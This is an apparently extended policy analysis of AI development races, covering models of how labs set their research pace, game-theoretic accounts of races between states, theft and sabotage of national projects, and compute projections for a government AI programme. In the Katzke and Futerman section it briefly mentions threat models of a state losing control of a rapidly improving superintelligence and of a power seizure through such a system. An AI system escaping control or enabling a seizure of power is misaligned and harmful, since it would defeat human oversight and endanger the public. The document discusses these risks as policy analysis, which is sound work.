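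A lab's one reason to slow down is that safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has happened yet, and adds it up over the takeoff period. The "value of a month" is how much one more month of delay reduces this total. A value of 1% means that the month lowers the total by 0.01, which reduces the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point when the total is small.

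There are two reasons to hurry. One is that profits next month are worth less than profits now, by the monthly discount rate *r*. The other is that an earlier lab is more likely to win the prize of commercial leadership. With *N* identical labs, a month of delay costs a lab *r* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*/*N*, where *k* is how sensitive the prize is to arriving early and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In return, the lab removes only 1/*N* of the hazard that the whole industry would remove by delaying together, because the other labs' systems are still dangerous. It accepts the delay only if that fraction is worth the cost. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition:

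value of a month ≥ *Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

Gan calls the right-hand side the lab's hurdle. In the baseline, *r* is 0.25% a month and *k* is 7.5% a month. At that value of *k*, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. The prize is worth three times what each lab's business would be worth without it, so *p* is 3/(3 + *N*), or 0.60 for two labs, 0.50 for three and 0.43 for four.

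| Labs | *Nr* | *k*(*N* − 1)*p* | Hurdle, per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months |
| 3 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months |
| 4 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months |

A common rule sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint profits. Its hurdle is low because all labs adjust their shares together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes, and because joint profits reflect the entire reduction in hazard.

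The first months of delay reduce the hazard much more than later ones. In a race between three labs, the labs stop slowing down at a research share of 50%, where another month of delay would reduce the hazard by 8.3%. Two labs will delay for a smaller reduction, so they keep slowing down until the research share is 11% and another month would reduce the hazard by only 5.0%. The takeoff period changes much less than the research share, because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace and that every lab's compute doubles every six months regardless.

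In the model, closing one of three labs would lengthen the takeoff period by almost ten months, while adding a fourth would shorten it by only about three and a half months. With four labs, each already spends everything on research except the 5% reserved for safety, so a fifth changes nothing. If the industry has five or six serious developers when takeoff begins, merging two of them might therefore not affect the pace of takeoff through research spending.

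Most of the hurdle comes from how much the prize depends on speed. With three separate labs, the takeoff period would be 55 months if speed had no effect on who won, and 29.4 months if speed mattered half as much as in the baseline. How much it matters is disputed. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman notes that people can switch easily between chatbots, whereas social networks kept users because their friends were there. He therefore doubts that one company will take most of the market, though he thinks having the very best model matters for national security. A government that became the largest customer, and bought only from the leader, would make the prize depend more on speed.

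### Does each extra lab add risk of its own?

The effect of the number of labs depends heavily on whether a new lab raises the industry's total hazard. In Gan's baseline, the total at a given research share is the same with two labs or five, so each lab in a larger industry is responsible for a smaller part. Gan also works out a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard.

With the baseline values, the hurdles in that version are 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Labs would take the same time in a race of two as in a race of five, between 18 and 27.7 months. In Gan's calculations, more labs still make a catastrophe more likely, because it could begin in more places, but they no longer make each lab faster.

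The second version seems closer to reality for accidents inside a particular lab, since a new company with its own models is a new source of danger. The baseline fits better if the labs build nearly the same systems and so share the same flaws. Reducing the number of labs to one has a large effect in both versions, because a lab with no rival doesn't have to hurry to win the prize. The takeoff period is then 69 months in the baseline and 55 in the second version.

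### Why labs that share everything slow down

Gan finds that labs would also reach the same slow pace, without a merger or a rule about speed, if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, so extra research by one lab brings every lab's arrival forward equally and doesn't improve that lab's chance of winning the prize. The research also makes every lab's systems more dangerous in the same proportion as it brings forward every lab's profits. Each lab therefore weighs the whole danger against the whole gain, as it would under a common rule, and total research falls to the same 0.06% of compute.

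This is the reverse of the earlier example, in which three laboratories that shared their findings each knew 20 discoveries instead of ten. Gan's model has no such gain, because it bases the shared frontier's pace on the labs' average research effort, so three labs that pool their findings get no further than one lab working alone. The model does capture the loss of the motive to do research. Both effects would exist in practice, so a government that ordered labs to exchange results might see a burst of progress as they learned from one another's existing findings, then a slower pace as they lost interest in paying for discoveries their rivals would get for free.

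Publication does less to reduce the incentive to race if it is delayed or incomplete. The discoverer keeps a head start for as long as publication is delayed, and labs still have a reason to race on any projects they keep private. Foreign labs can also read anything domestic labs publish. A government could restrict the findings to a closed group of companies, but it would have to prevent leaks.

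### When only one lab slows down

A state that controls one lab out of several can slow the race only a little. Gan considers a case where one of three labs cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06% while the others remain free to choose. This is the closest his model comes to a very cautious public project that has replaced a private one. The other two labs cut their research from 50% to 35% and, by Gan's formula for arrival dates, finish in about 20 months instead of 18. Applying the same limit to every lab would delay the frontier by 51 months.

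The two rivals slow down only because the prize is large. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint by one lab can make the others slower or faster, depending on how large the prize is relative to the rest of their business. The baseline values are exactly at the threshold between the two, where rivals don't respond, and with a smaller prize they would speed up. This is less encouraging than the UChicago Harris account, in which competitors also slow down in response to a credible commitment.

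Safety requirements can speed up a race. If the government required all three labs to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they would raise capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from their customers. They would have less reason to delay, because better safety knowledge would leave less risk for a delay to reduce. The takeoff period would shorten to about 16 months, though the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

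### Models in which competition matters less

In two other models, rivals do not always make one another faster. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop for good. The two firms always go at least as far as a single firm without competitors would, and never further than a firm that wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. But when a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage gain in profit that a firm gets from its own progress, these two limits are the same, so two firms stop exactly where a single firm would.

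This works because each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, and stops too. If the news takes long enough to arrive, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace. A government office that verified what each lab was doing could therefore slow the race without owning or merging any labs, but only if the firms already wanted to stop together.

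*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release an AI system. If releasing first brings a large advantage, competition makes firms release too early. But if firms can learn from their rivals' mistakes, each has a reason to wait for another to go first. Frontier AI companies have shown little sign of waiting, so the first case probably describes them better. The second could apply to an especially dangerous kind of system, where other companies would learn about the problems from the first one to deploy it.

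Most of these models also assume that the competitors start from equal positions. Older work on patent races, which Fudenberg and Koh trace to the late 1970s, includes cases in which a firm that is far behind gives up. A programme that gave one company most of the country's chips could have this effect. The favoured company would have more compute, but its rivals might stop trying to catch up, and it would then have less reason to hurry.

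### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months for three labs is an input to Gan's model. Gan took this figure, the number of labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He then chose the value of *k* that makes labs race at exactly that speed. The calibration is an illustration, so the useful results are the comparisons of how much longer or shorter the period becomes when something changes.

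Some of these comparisons depend on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule allows more research, and the takeoff period is about 48 months instead of 69. Below about 12%, Gan can't fit the model, because labs would go faster than the assumed speed even without a prize. If the risk is 5%, competition should have much less effect on pace, since even a lone developer would see little reason to hold back.

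The 69-month takeoff period also depends on hardware. The labs' compute would double more than 11 times in that period, so 0.06% of it at the end would be several times the research compute that a lab used at full speed at the beginning. The labs are mostly waiting for a compute overhang to build up. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs do. If investors stopped building data centres because research had almost stopped, the takeoff period would be even longer. The model also leaves customer revenue out of the labs' decisions, so moving chips from customers to research has no downside for them, which probably makes them too quick to do so in the four-lab case.

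Gan also gives every lab the same compute regardless of how many there are. The two-lab case therefore describes an industry in which one company has closed and its chips have disappeared, whereas a merger would give those chips to the remaining labs. This makes little difference within the model. The two labs choose to limit research to 11% of their compute, and with half as much compute again, they would spend a smaller share on research and still take 27.7 months. Likewise, a single merged project with three labs' chips and the common rule's goals would use about 0.02% of its compute for research and take 69 months.

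Pooled compute speeds up a merged project only if its managers want to go fast. If the project kept 50% of its compute on research, having three times the chips would make its research about 1.7 times as fast at any given level of capability and shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to about 12.5. This assumes that a state project is as competent as a firm. The extra chips would offset a loss of up to about 42% in research productivity. With a larger loss, the merged project would be slower than the companies it replaced, even at full effort. If bureaucracy, secrecy and lost staff reduced productivity by 27%, as in the earlier example of three losses of 10% each, the project would still be faster.

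So the same merger could lead to a takeoff period of 12.5 months or 69, depending on what the government wanted. A government with no foreign competitor might choose the longer one. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, which are the main reason a government would choose the shorter one. If a rival state were going to finish in month 24, a common rule that held American labs to month 69 would delay the world's frontier by only six months, from month 18 to month 24, and the rival would finish 45 months before the American labs.

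## Models of races between states

In that example the rival state finished in month 24 whatever the American labs did. A real rival would probably react to a national programme, as the Soviet Union did to the American atomic bomb. How strongly it reacts determines whether the programme's sponsor gains a lead or only brings AGI forward for everyone.

### Speeding up now in order to pause later

In their Forethought note on centralising AI projects, Hadshar and Davidson argue that a country might do best to hurry before the most dangerous stage of AI development so that it can be careful once it gets there. They think a pause would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is especially useful. A country can pause at that stage for a while if it is well ahead of its rival, but not if its lead is only a month.

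Suppose that, without a national programme, the home country would reach AGI in month 24 and its rival in month 36, and that the programme saves the home country six months.

| Case | Home country | Rival | Lead, and so the longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | month 24 | month 36 | 12 months |
| Programme; rival doesn't react | month 18 | month 36 | 18 months |
| Programme; rival saves 6 months | month 18 | month 30 | 12 months |
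| Programme; rival saves 9 months | month 18 | month 27 | 9 months |

The lead grows only if the rival saves less time than the sponsor does. In the last case the programme shortens the lead from 12 months to 9, and both countries arrive sooner.

Even if the rival doesn't react, the programme creates no extra time overall. A leader that spends its whole lead on a pause resumes work in month 36 with or without the programme, but with the programme it has AGI for 18 of those months instead of 12. The extra six months come out of the earlier stage, when researchers would have been learning from weaker systems. Having AGI for longer helps if safety researchers need to study very capable systems or use them to do some of the research. It helps less with laws and treaties, because, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues, many social processes can't go much faster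 however good the technology is.

Hadshar and Davidson themselves point out two weaknesses in the argument. First, China might respond by centralising its own AI development, and might do it faster and more efficiently. Second, a government that has justified its programme as a way to beat China may find it politically hard to stop once it is ahead. If it would use half of a 12-month lead for a pause without the programme, but only a quarter of an 18-month lead with it, the programme shortens the pause from 6 months to 4.5. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would make China speed up and try harder to steal American models, intensifying the race.

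A rival needs time to notice a programme and respond. If it responds in month 6, with 30 months of work left, it has to work at about 1.4 times its normal speed to finish nine months early. If it noticed the programme only in month 18 and then worked at the same speed, it would finish only 5.4 months early, and the sponsor's lead would be 12.6 months instead of 9. Secrecy could therefore add several months to the sponsor's lead, if a government could keep such a large programme secret.

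### Racing as a problem of trust

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. The other is that states understand this advantage, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid a race.

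Their argument depends on how a state ranks four outcomes. The table compares their ranking with two from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, one from their reconstruction of the case for racing and one from their revision of it. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers mean better outcomes for the state.

| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
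|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Their revision | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. The bottom row is what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, in which each state does best by matching its rival. With their payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore be quite unreliable and still prevent a race. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections anyway, because the data centres for such a project would be hard to hide. They add that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

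The result depends heavily on the low value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think a state that raced alone would risk an attack by its rivals, then losing control of a system that had improved very quickly, and finally a seizure of power at home by whoever controlled the system. A government that expected to avoid these dangers would put the value of racing alone above 10, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. They also accept that fear can make a state race. If a state sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, racing will seem safer.

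Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the case for racing by lowering the value of a race between both states from 2 to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. They also lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not let a state dominate the others. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because racing is now worth the same as restraint if the rival holds back and is still better if the rival races. Any chance that the rival will race is therefore enough to favour racing.

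Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint must therefore depend on their other claim, that a state's choice affects its rival's. If racing would make the rival certain to race, restraint is the better choice when it gives more than a one in three chance that the rival will hold back. If the rival would do the same thing either way, restraint is never the better choice under these payoffs. They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but this last result depends only on the order.

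### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a worse catastrophe may not make states more careful if the catastrophe would hit everyone. The model also applies to firms, but Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind.

Each state decides whether to deploy AGI first or let the other do so. Let *V* be the value of AGI to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it is safe, and *D* the damage that a catastrophe does to each state. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

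first state: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second state: −(1 − *π*)*D*

With invented values of 50 for *V*, 10 for *I*, 80% for *π* and 200 for *D*, the first state can expect −10 and the second −40, so each would rather go first, even at an expected loss. If the damage doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −50 and −80, but going first is still better by 30 because the damage lowers both payoffs equally. A nuclear standoff is different because a state that decides not to strike first can expect the peace to continue. Greater damage then makes striking first less attractive without making restraint any worse.

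Rivalry also brings deployment forward. With these numbers, a state that fears coming second will deploy once AGI is worth 12.5, while a state without a rival would wait until it was worth 62.5. If the value doubled every year and the chance of safety stayed the same, the state without a rival would deploy 2.3 years later. In practice the difference would be smaller, since safety would probably improve while that state waited.

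But the comparison assumes that if one state doesn't deploy, the other will. If neither did, each would get 0, which is better than −10. The same payoffs can therefore produce a trust dilemma if the states expect each other to wait, or a rush if they don't. Tan differs from Katzke and Futerman mainly in assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default, whereas they ask whether states should start racing.

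Fear of catastrophe can even make a state hurry if it thinks its rival is more careless. Suppose the home country believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. The advantage of going first then grows with the damage a catastrophe would cause, from 50 when the damage is 200 to 70 when it is 400. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race by itself and might speed it up. It would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers deposit a large sum that they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified system.

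Sharing the prize would also change the payoffs. In the example, guaranteeing the second state about 44% of the value of AGI would make the first state wait as long as a planner who counted both countries' losses. But the second state would have to trust that guarantee, and in this model the winner gains complete dominance over the second state.

### Whether it helps to know the rival's position

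*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which developers trade safety for a better chance of winning. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, a disaster would affect both, and luck can now help decide the winner. Neither model represents time, but giving up safety for performance is a reasonable proxy for haste.

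In models of races between states, the danger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small advantage in performance raises a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When a race isn't very decisive, luck matters a lot and a state gains little by cutting corners on safety.

When states know each other's capabilities, the effect on safety depends on the gap between them. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because both expect the leader to win, while those that learn they are close cut back drastically on safety. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety is proportional to its advantage. A leader with half the advantage it would need to take every precaution runs a 50% risk of disaster, and one with a tenth of it runs a 90% risk. Averaged over all possible gaps, it is safer for capabilities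 to be public than private unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that the better performer is almost certain to win.

Better information about a rival can slow a race down or speed it up, and the Cold War offers an example of each. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, a mistake that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged by boasting. The United States rushed to build its own, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information would probably have slowed the Americans down. In the satellite race, news of Soviet progress sped them up. President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed less than four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose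 these cases to fit the model, so the cases can't show which effect is more common. The missile build-up also differs from a race to AGI, because it consisted largely of making more of a known weapon, whereas AGI still has to be invented.

Publicity about a national AI programme could therefore slow a rival down or speed it up. The rival might give up if it learned it was hopelessly behind, but hurry if it learned it was close. Secrecy carries a different risk, that the rival might overestimate how advanced the programme is.

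Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that a fast race could be safer than a slow one. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks the greatest danger is the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. From 1945 to 1962, similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived sooner and governments could follow one another's progress, there would be less time for a disastrous misjudgement. She also hopes AGI would help leaders predict how rivals would interpret their actions in a crisis.

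Kreps recommends speed, together with visibility that is supposed to make it safe. This doesn't require full openness, since published test results and signs of how much compute each developer uses would be enough. A programme on a secure site, of the kind Aschenbrenner described, would have the speed but lack the visibility, because it would provide less of this information than private companies do now.

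She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Shortening 20 years of uncertainty to 10 might prevent several crises, but if AGI is two years away, a programme that saves six months prevents much less uncertainty and leaves governments even less time to adjust. In the same collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He considers the speed itself dangerous because competition makes developers cut corners. Companies that once held some models back for many months before release now often give outside testers only days or weeks.

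Visibility into a rival's progress might also stop calming states as AGI gets closer. Tan expects reliable monitoring to ease the race while neither state is near the goal, since a leader that knows its rival can't deploy soon has no reason to rush. Near the end, the state that is behind would learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and it might deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. Kreps's argument therefore seems most plausible when the race is far from its end or coming second is tolerable.

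### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard out

A leader might also be able to stop a rival from racing by sharing technology with it. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager (2022), models a bargain like the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons in exchange for help with civilian nuclear technology. In the AI version, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.

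Sharing discoveries with the laggard in return for its not racing would work better than paying it money. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader cheats. If the deal were for money, the leader would stop paying once it was far enough ahead, and the laggard, knowing this, would refuse.

The size of the gap can determine whether the bargain holds. In one of Stafford and Trager's calculations, where the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable, the bargain holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather try to overtake it. If the leader is three or more ahead, it fears losing so little that it stops sharing, and the laggard goes back to its own research. A national programme that increased the gap from two discoveries to three could therefore bring a rival back into the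 race. This doesn't happen when ordinary advances are worth little, because a laggard that is far enough behind then gives up even without a bargain.

The bargain hardly slows progress at the frontier in this model. The leader does the same research either way, so the most advanced AI arrives later only if the laggard would have overtaken the leader. The main benefit is fewer accidents, since only one state is trying out new systems. A real leader that no longer feared being overtaken might also choose to slow down, but Stafford and Trager don't model that choice.

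### Theft and sabotage

A rival can respond to a programme without speeding up its own research. It can steal the leader's results, so that it has less research left to do, or delay the leader by damaging its project. Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project has trouble avoiding both, because weak security lets rivals keep up by stealing from it, while strong security gives rivals that fear for their survival more reason to attack it.

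They see three ways to avoid an attack by the rival and doubt that any of them would work. The rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it isn't racing and the main reason for the programme disappears. The leader might hide its progress, but its data centres, power use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or the rival might expect to win and so not attack, but that requires a very close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

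At present, theft looks easier than sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level can resist the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching the top two levels would take more than a few months. Competitors can also train their own models on a leading model's answers, and catching up is usually cheaper than advancing the frontier. A 12-month lead in public test results may therefore be worth much less against a rival willing to copy.

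A programme meant to save time can cause a delay if it provokes sabotage. In the example at the start, the programme brought the home country's AGI forward from month 24 to month 18. If it also provoked attacks that delayed the work by eight months, the home country would finish in month 26, two months later than without the programme. A merged project would be more vulnerable to sabotage than several companies, because a single attack could stop more of the country's work.

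Some strategists would use the threat of sabotage to slow everyone down. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call their version "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that tried to build superintelligence would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could slow development for a while but couldn't stop it, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. For example, if better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, destroying three quarters of a project's chips would set it back about two years, or less if it could replace them. They also worry that as projects became harder to hack, missile strikes would become the only remaining threat.

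States may be reluctant to use force to stop a rival's AI programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Officials might also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly and rapidly improving themselves. They also expect a race to raise the risk of war over Taiwan, and such a war could slow AI development in both the United States and China by cutting off their supply of chips.

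The motive for an attack depends on how decisive governments think superintelligence would be. James Fearon argues in the Kreps and colleagues collection that even a country with AGI couldn't reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or defend itself against all of them. If he is right, a country that came second would still be safe from invasion and would have much less reason to race or to attack. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might still order an attack.

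### Whether the rival is already at full speed

A programme can't provoke a rival into speeding up if the rival is already doing everything it can. In that case the programme's lead grows by the full six months in the example, minus any losses to theft and sabotage. A rival that has been holding back, because its leaders don't believe in AGI or would rather spend the money elsewhere, can speed up, and a foreign crash programme gives it a reason to.

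Much of the disagreement about racing is over whether China is already racing. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that there was no race to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They feared that an American decision to race could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear set on racing to superintelligence. If so, China could speed up a great deal in response to an American push. But it might also start racing soon for reasons of its own.

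An American government would have to decide without knowing which description was right. Suppose the American lead would be 12 months without a programme. With one, it would be 18 months if the rival can't speed up, and 9 if the rival responds by saving nine months. The programme lengthens the lead on average as long as the chance of that response is below two in three. At even odds the average lead is 13.5 months, a gain of only six weeks, and AGI arrives six months sooner in both cases.

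## Projections from computing power

The six months saved in those examples was an invented figure. In July 2025, Berg and Ho made an estimate based on how many chips a national project could buy and how much electricity it could find to run them. They concluded that such a project could bring the growth of training runs forward by about two years. They assumed the project would have money and political support, and they didn't estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive.

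### How Berg and Ho reach two years

The Apollo programme took about 0.8% of American GDP at its peak, twice the Manhattan Project's share. The same share of GDP in 2025 was about $244 billion. Berg and Ho suppose that a project spends this much each year for three years, that 80% of it goes on hardware, and that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. If all the chips then worked on one training run for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations.

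Berg and Ho also made an estimate based on chip supply, by extrapolating Nvidia's sales. A project that took over most of the AI chips in the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit of compute. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between their two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that used in the largest training run known in mid-2025.

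The chips would need about 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho don't expect this to stop the project, because power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. They estimate that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

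The two-year gain comes from comparing the project with the existing trend. At fourfold growth a year, a 500-fold increase takes about four and a half years. The largest training run at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, dated from early 2025, so companies would have reached 2 × 10²⁹ operations in about mid-2029. An earlier Epoch AI study had found runs of that size feasible by 2030. The gain depends heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI has also put growth since 2020 at about fivefold a year, and at that rate companies would reach the same scale around the end of 2028, only a year after the project.

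Pooling compute accounts for about half of the two years. Berg and Ho estimate that it would give one project four to five times as much compute as the largest developer. If compute grows fourfold every year, a project with 4.5 times as much is ahead by log 4.5 / log 4, or 1.08 years. This holds even if the project can't get power any faster and puts the usual fraction of its compute into its largest training run.

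Computing power that grows fourfold a year increases by a factor of 16 in two years, so the project would need a further factor of about 3.6. That would have to come from getting electricity sooner and using more of the chips in a single run. It would not come from outspending the companies, because Nvidia's sales were already on course to match the Apollo programme's peak spending.

### What has happened since

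Companies have since spent far more than Berg and Ho's project would have. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the 2026 capital spending plans of five of them: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns xAI. The total of $828 billion is more than Berg and Ho's project would spend in three years. On their figures, it is about 2.7% of GDP, more than three times Apollo's peak share. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four of the companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone. Most of this money goes to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

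The number of chips has also grown faster than projected. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth at 2.6 times, which implies about 52 million at the end of 2026. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027* that many readers thought aggressive, had projected 40 million. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. If their share has held, they now own about 37 million, more than Berg and Ho's project would have had a year later.

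| | Berg and Ho's project, end of 2027 | Industry, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $244 billion | up to $828 billion, by five companies |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 27 million | about 37 million, with five owners |
| Largest single site | 27 million, if built in one place | more than 1 million |
| Largest known training run | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |

Training runs have grown much less than the stock of chips. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1/400 of the project's figure. Developers publish few of these figures, so larger runs have probably taken place. But even on the fourfold trend, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use only about 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

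The difference comes mostly from how companies use their chips. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A government could direct more compute to final training runs, but it would then have fewer experiments to learn from and less revenue to pay for chips.

A government project also couldn't easily put the chips in one place. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expects the largest at the start of 2028 to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s, so a training run on 27 million would have to be spread over many sites. Epoch AI considered this technically feasible in its earlier study.

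### What pooling would gain now

The gain from pooling compute depends on how far ahead the largest developer already is. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that the five largest American developers used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1.74 million at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, just under 1 million at Meta's laboratory and 0.62 million at SpaceX's. Together they had 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The individual figures are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million.

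How many months this is worth depends on how fast the largest developer's compute would have grown by itself. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, whereas the rate of 2.6 in the table is for the whole world's compute.

| What the government pools | Compute, compared with the largest developer | Gain if its compute would grow 4× a year | Gain if it would grow 2.6× a year |
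|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal leaders | 2× | 6 months | 9 months |
| The five developers above | 3.5× | 11 months | 16 months |
| Berg and Ho's estimate | 4.5× | 13 months | 19 months |
| All working chips of the five largest owners | about 6.5× | 16 months | 24 months |

The last row would mean taking chips from AI developers, cloud customers, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts.

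Berg and Ho's estimate of a gain of about a year has therefore held up fairly well, but the gain could shrink. The five developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a much larger share. If those two companies' combined share rose by a third each year, it would go from 20% to about 80% in five years. Two companies would then already hold most of the compute, and a government that merged them would gain only six to nine months if they were equal in size.

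### How much a government could still add

Lack of money is no longer an obvious obstacle to companies buying AI chips, so the case for the state paying for them is weaker than it seemed in 2025. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's data centres, reports that lenders committed nearly $50 billion to an expansion the company had announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. The chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed most of the loan for the chips. Lenders wanted 5.75% interest on the main guaranteed part and 8.5% on a smaller part without a guarantee. A government could provide a similar guarantee, but it would lower a developer's interest rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, and probably less, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first.

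Public money would matter more if investors lost confidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders paid out more for operations and construction than they took in during the third quarter. Share prices fell sharply at the end of October, partly because of the cost. If private investment collapsed, a state that kept buying chips could sustain progress that would otherwise stall.

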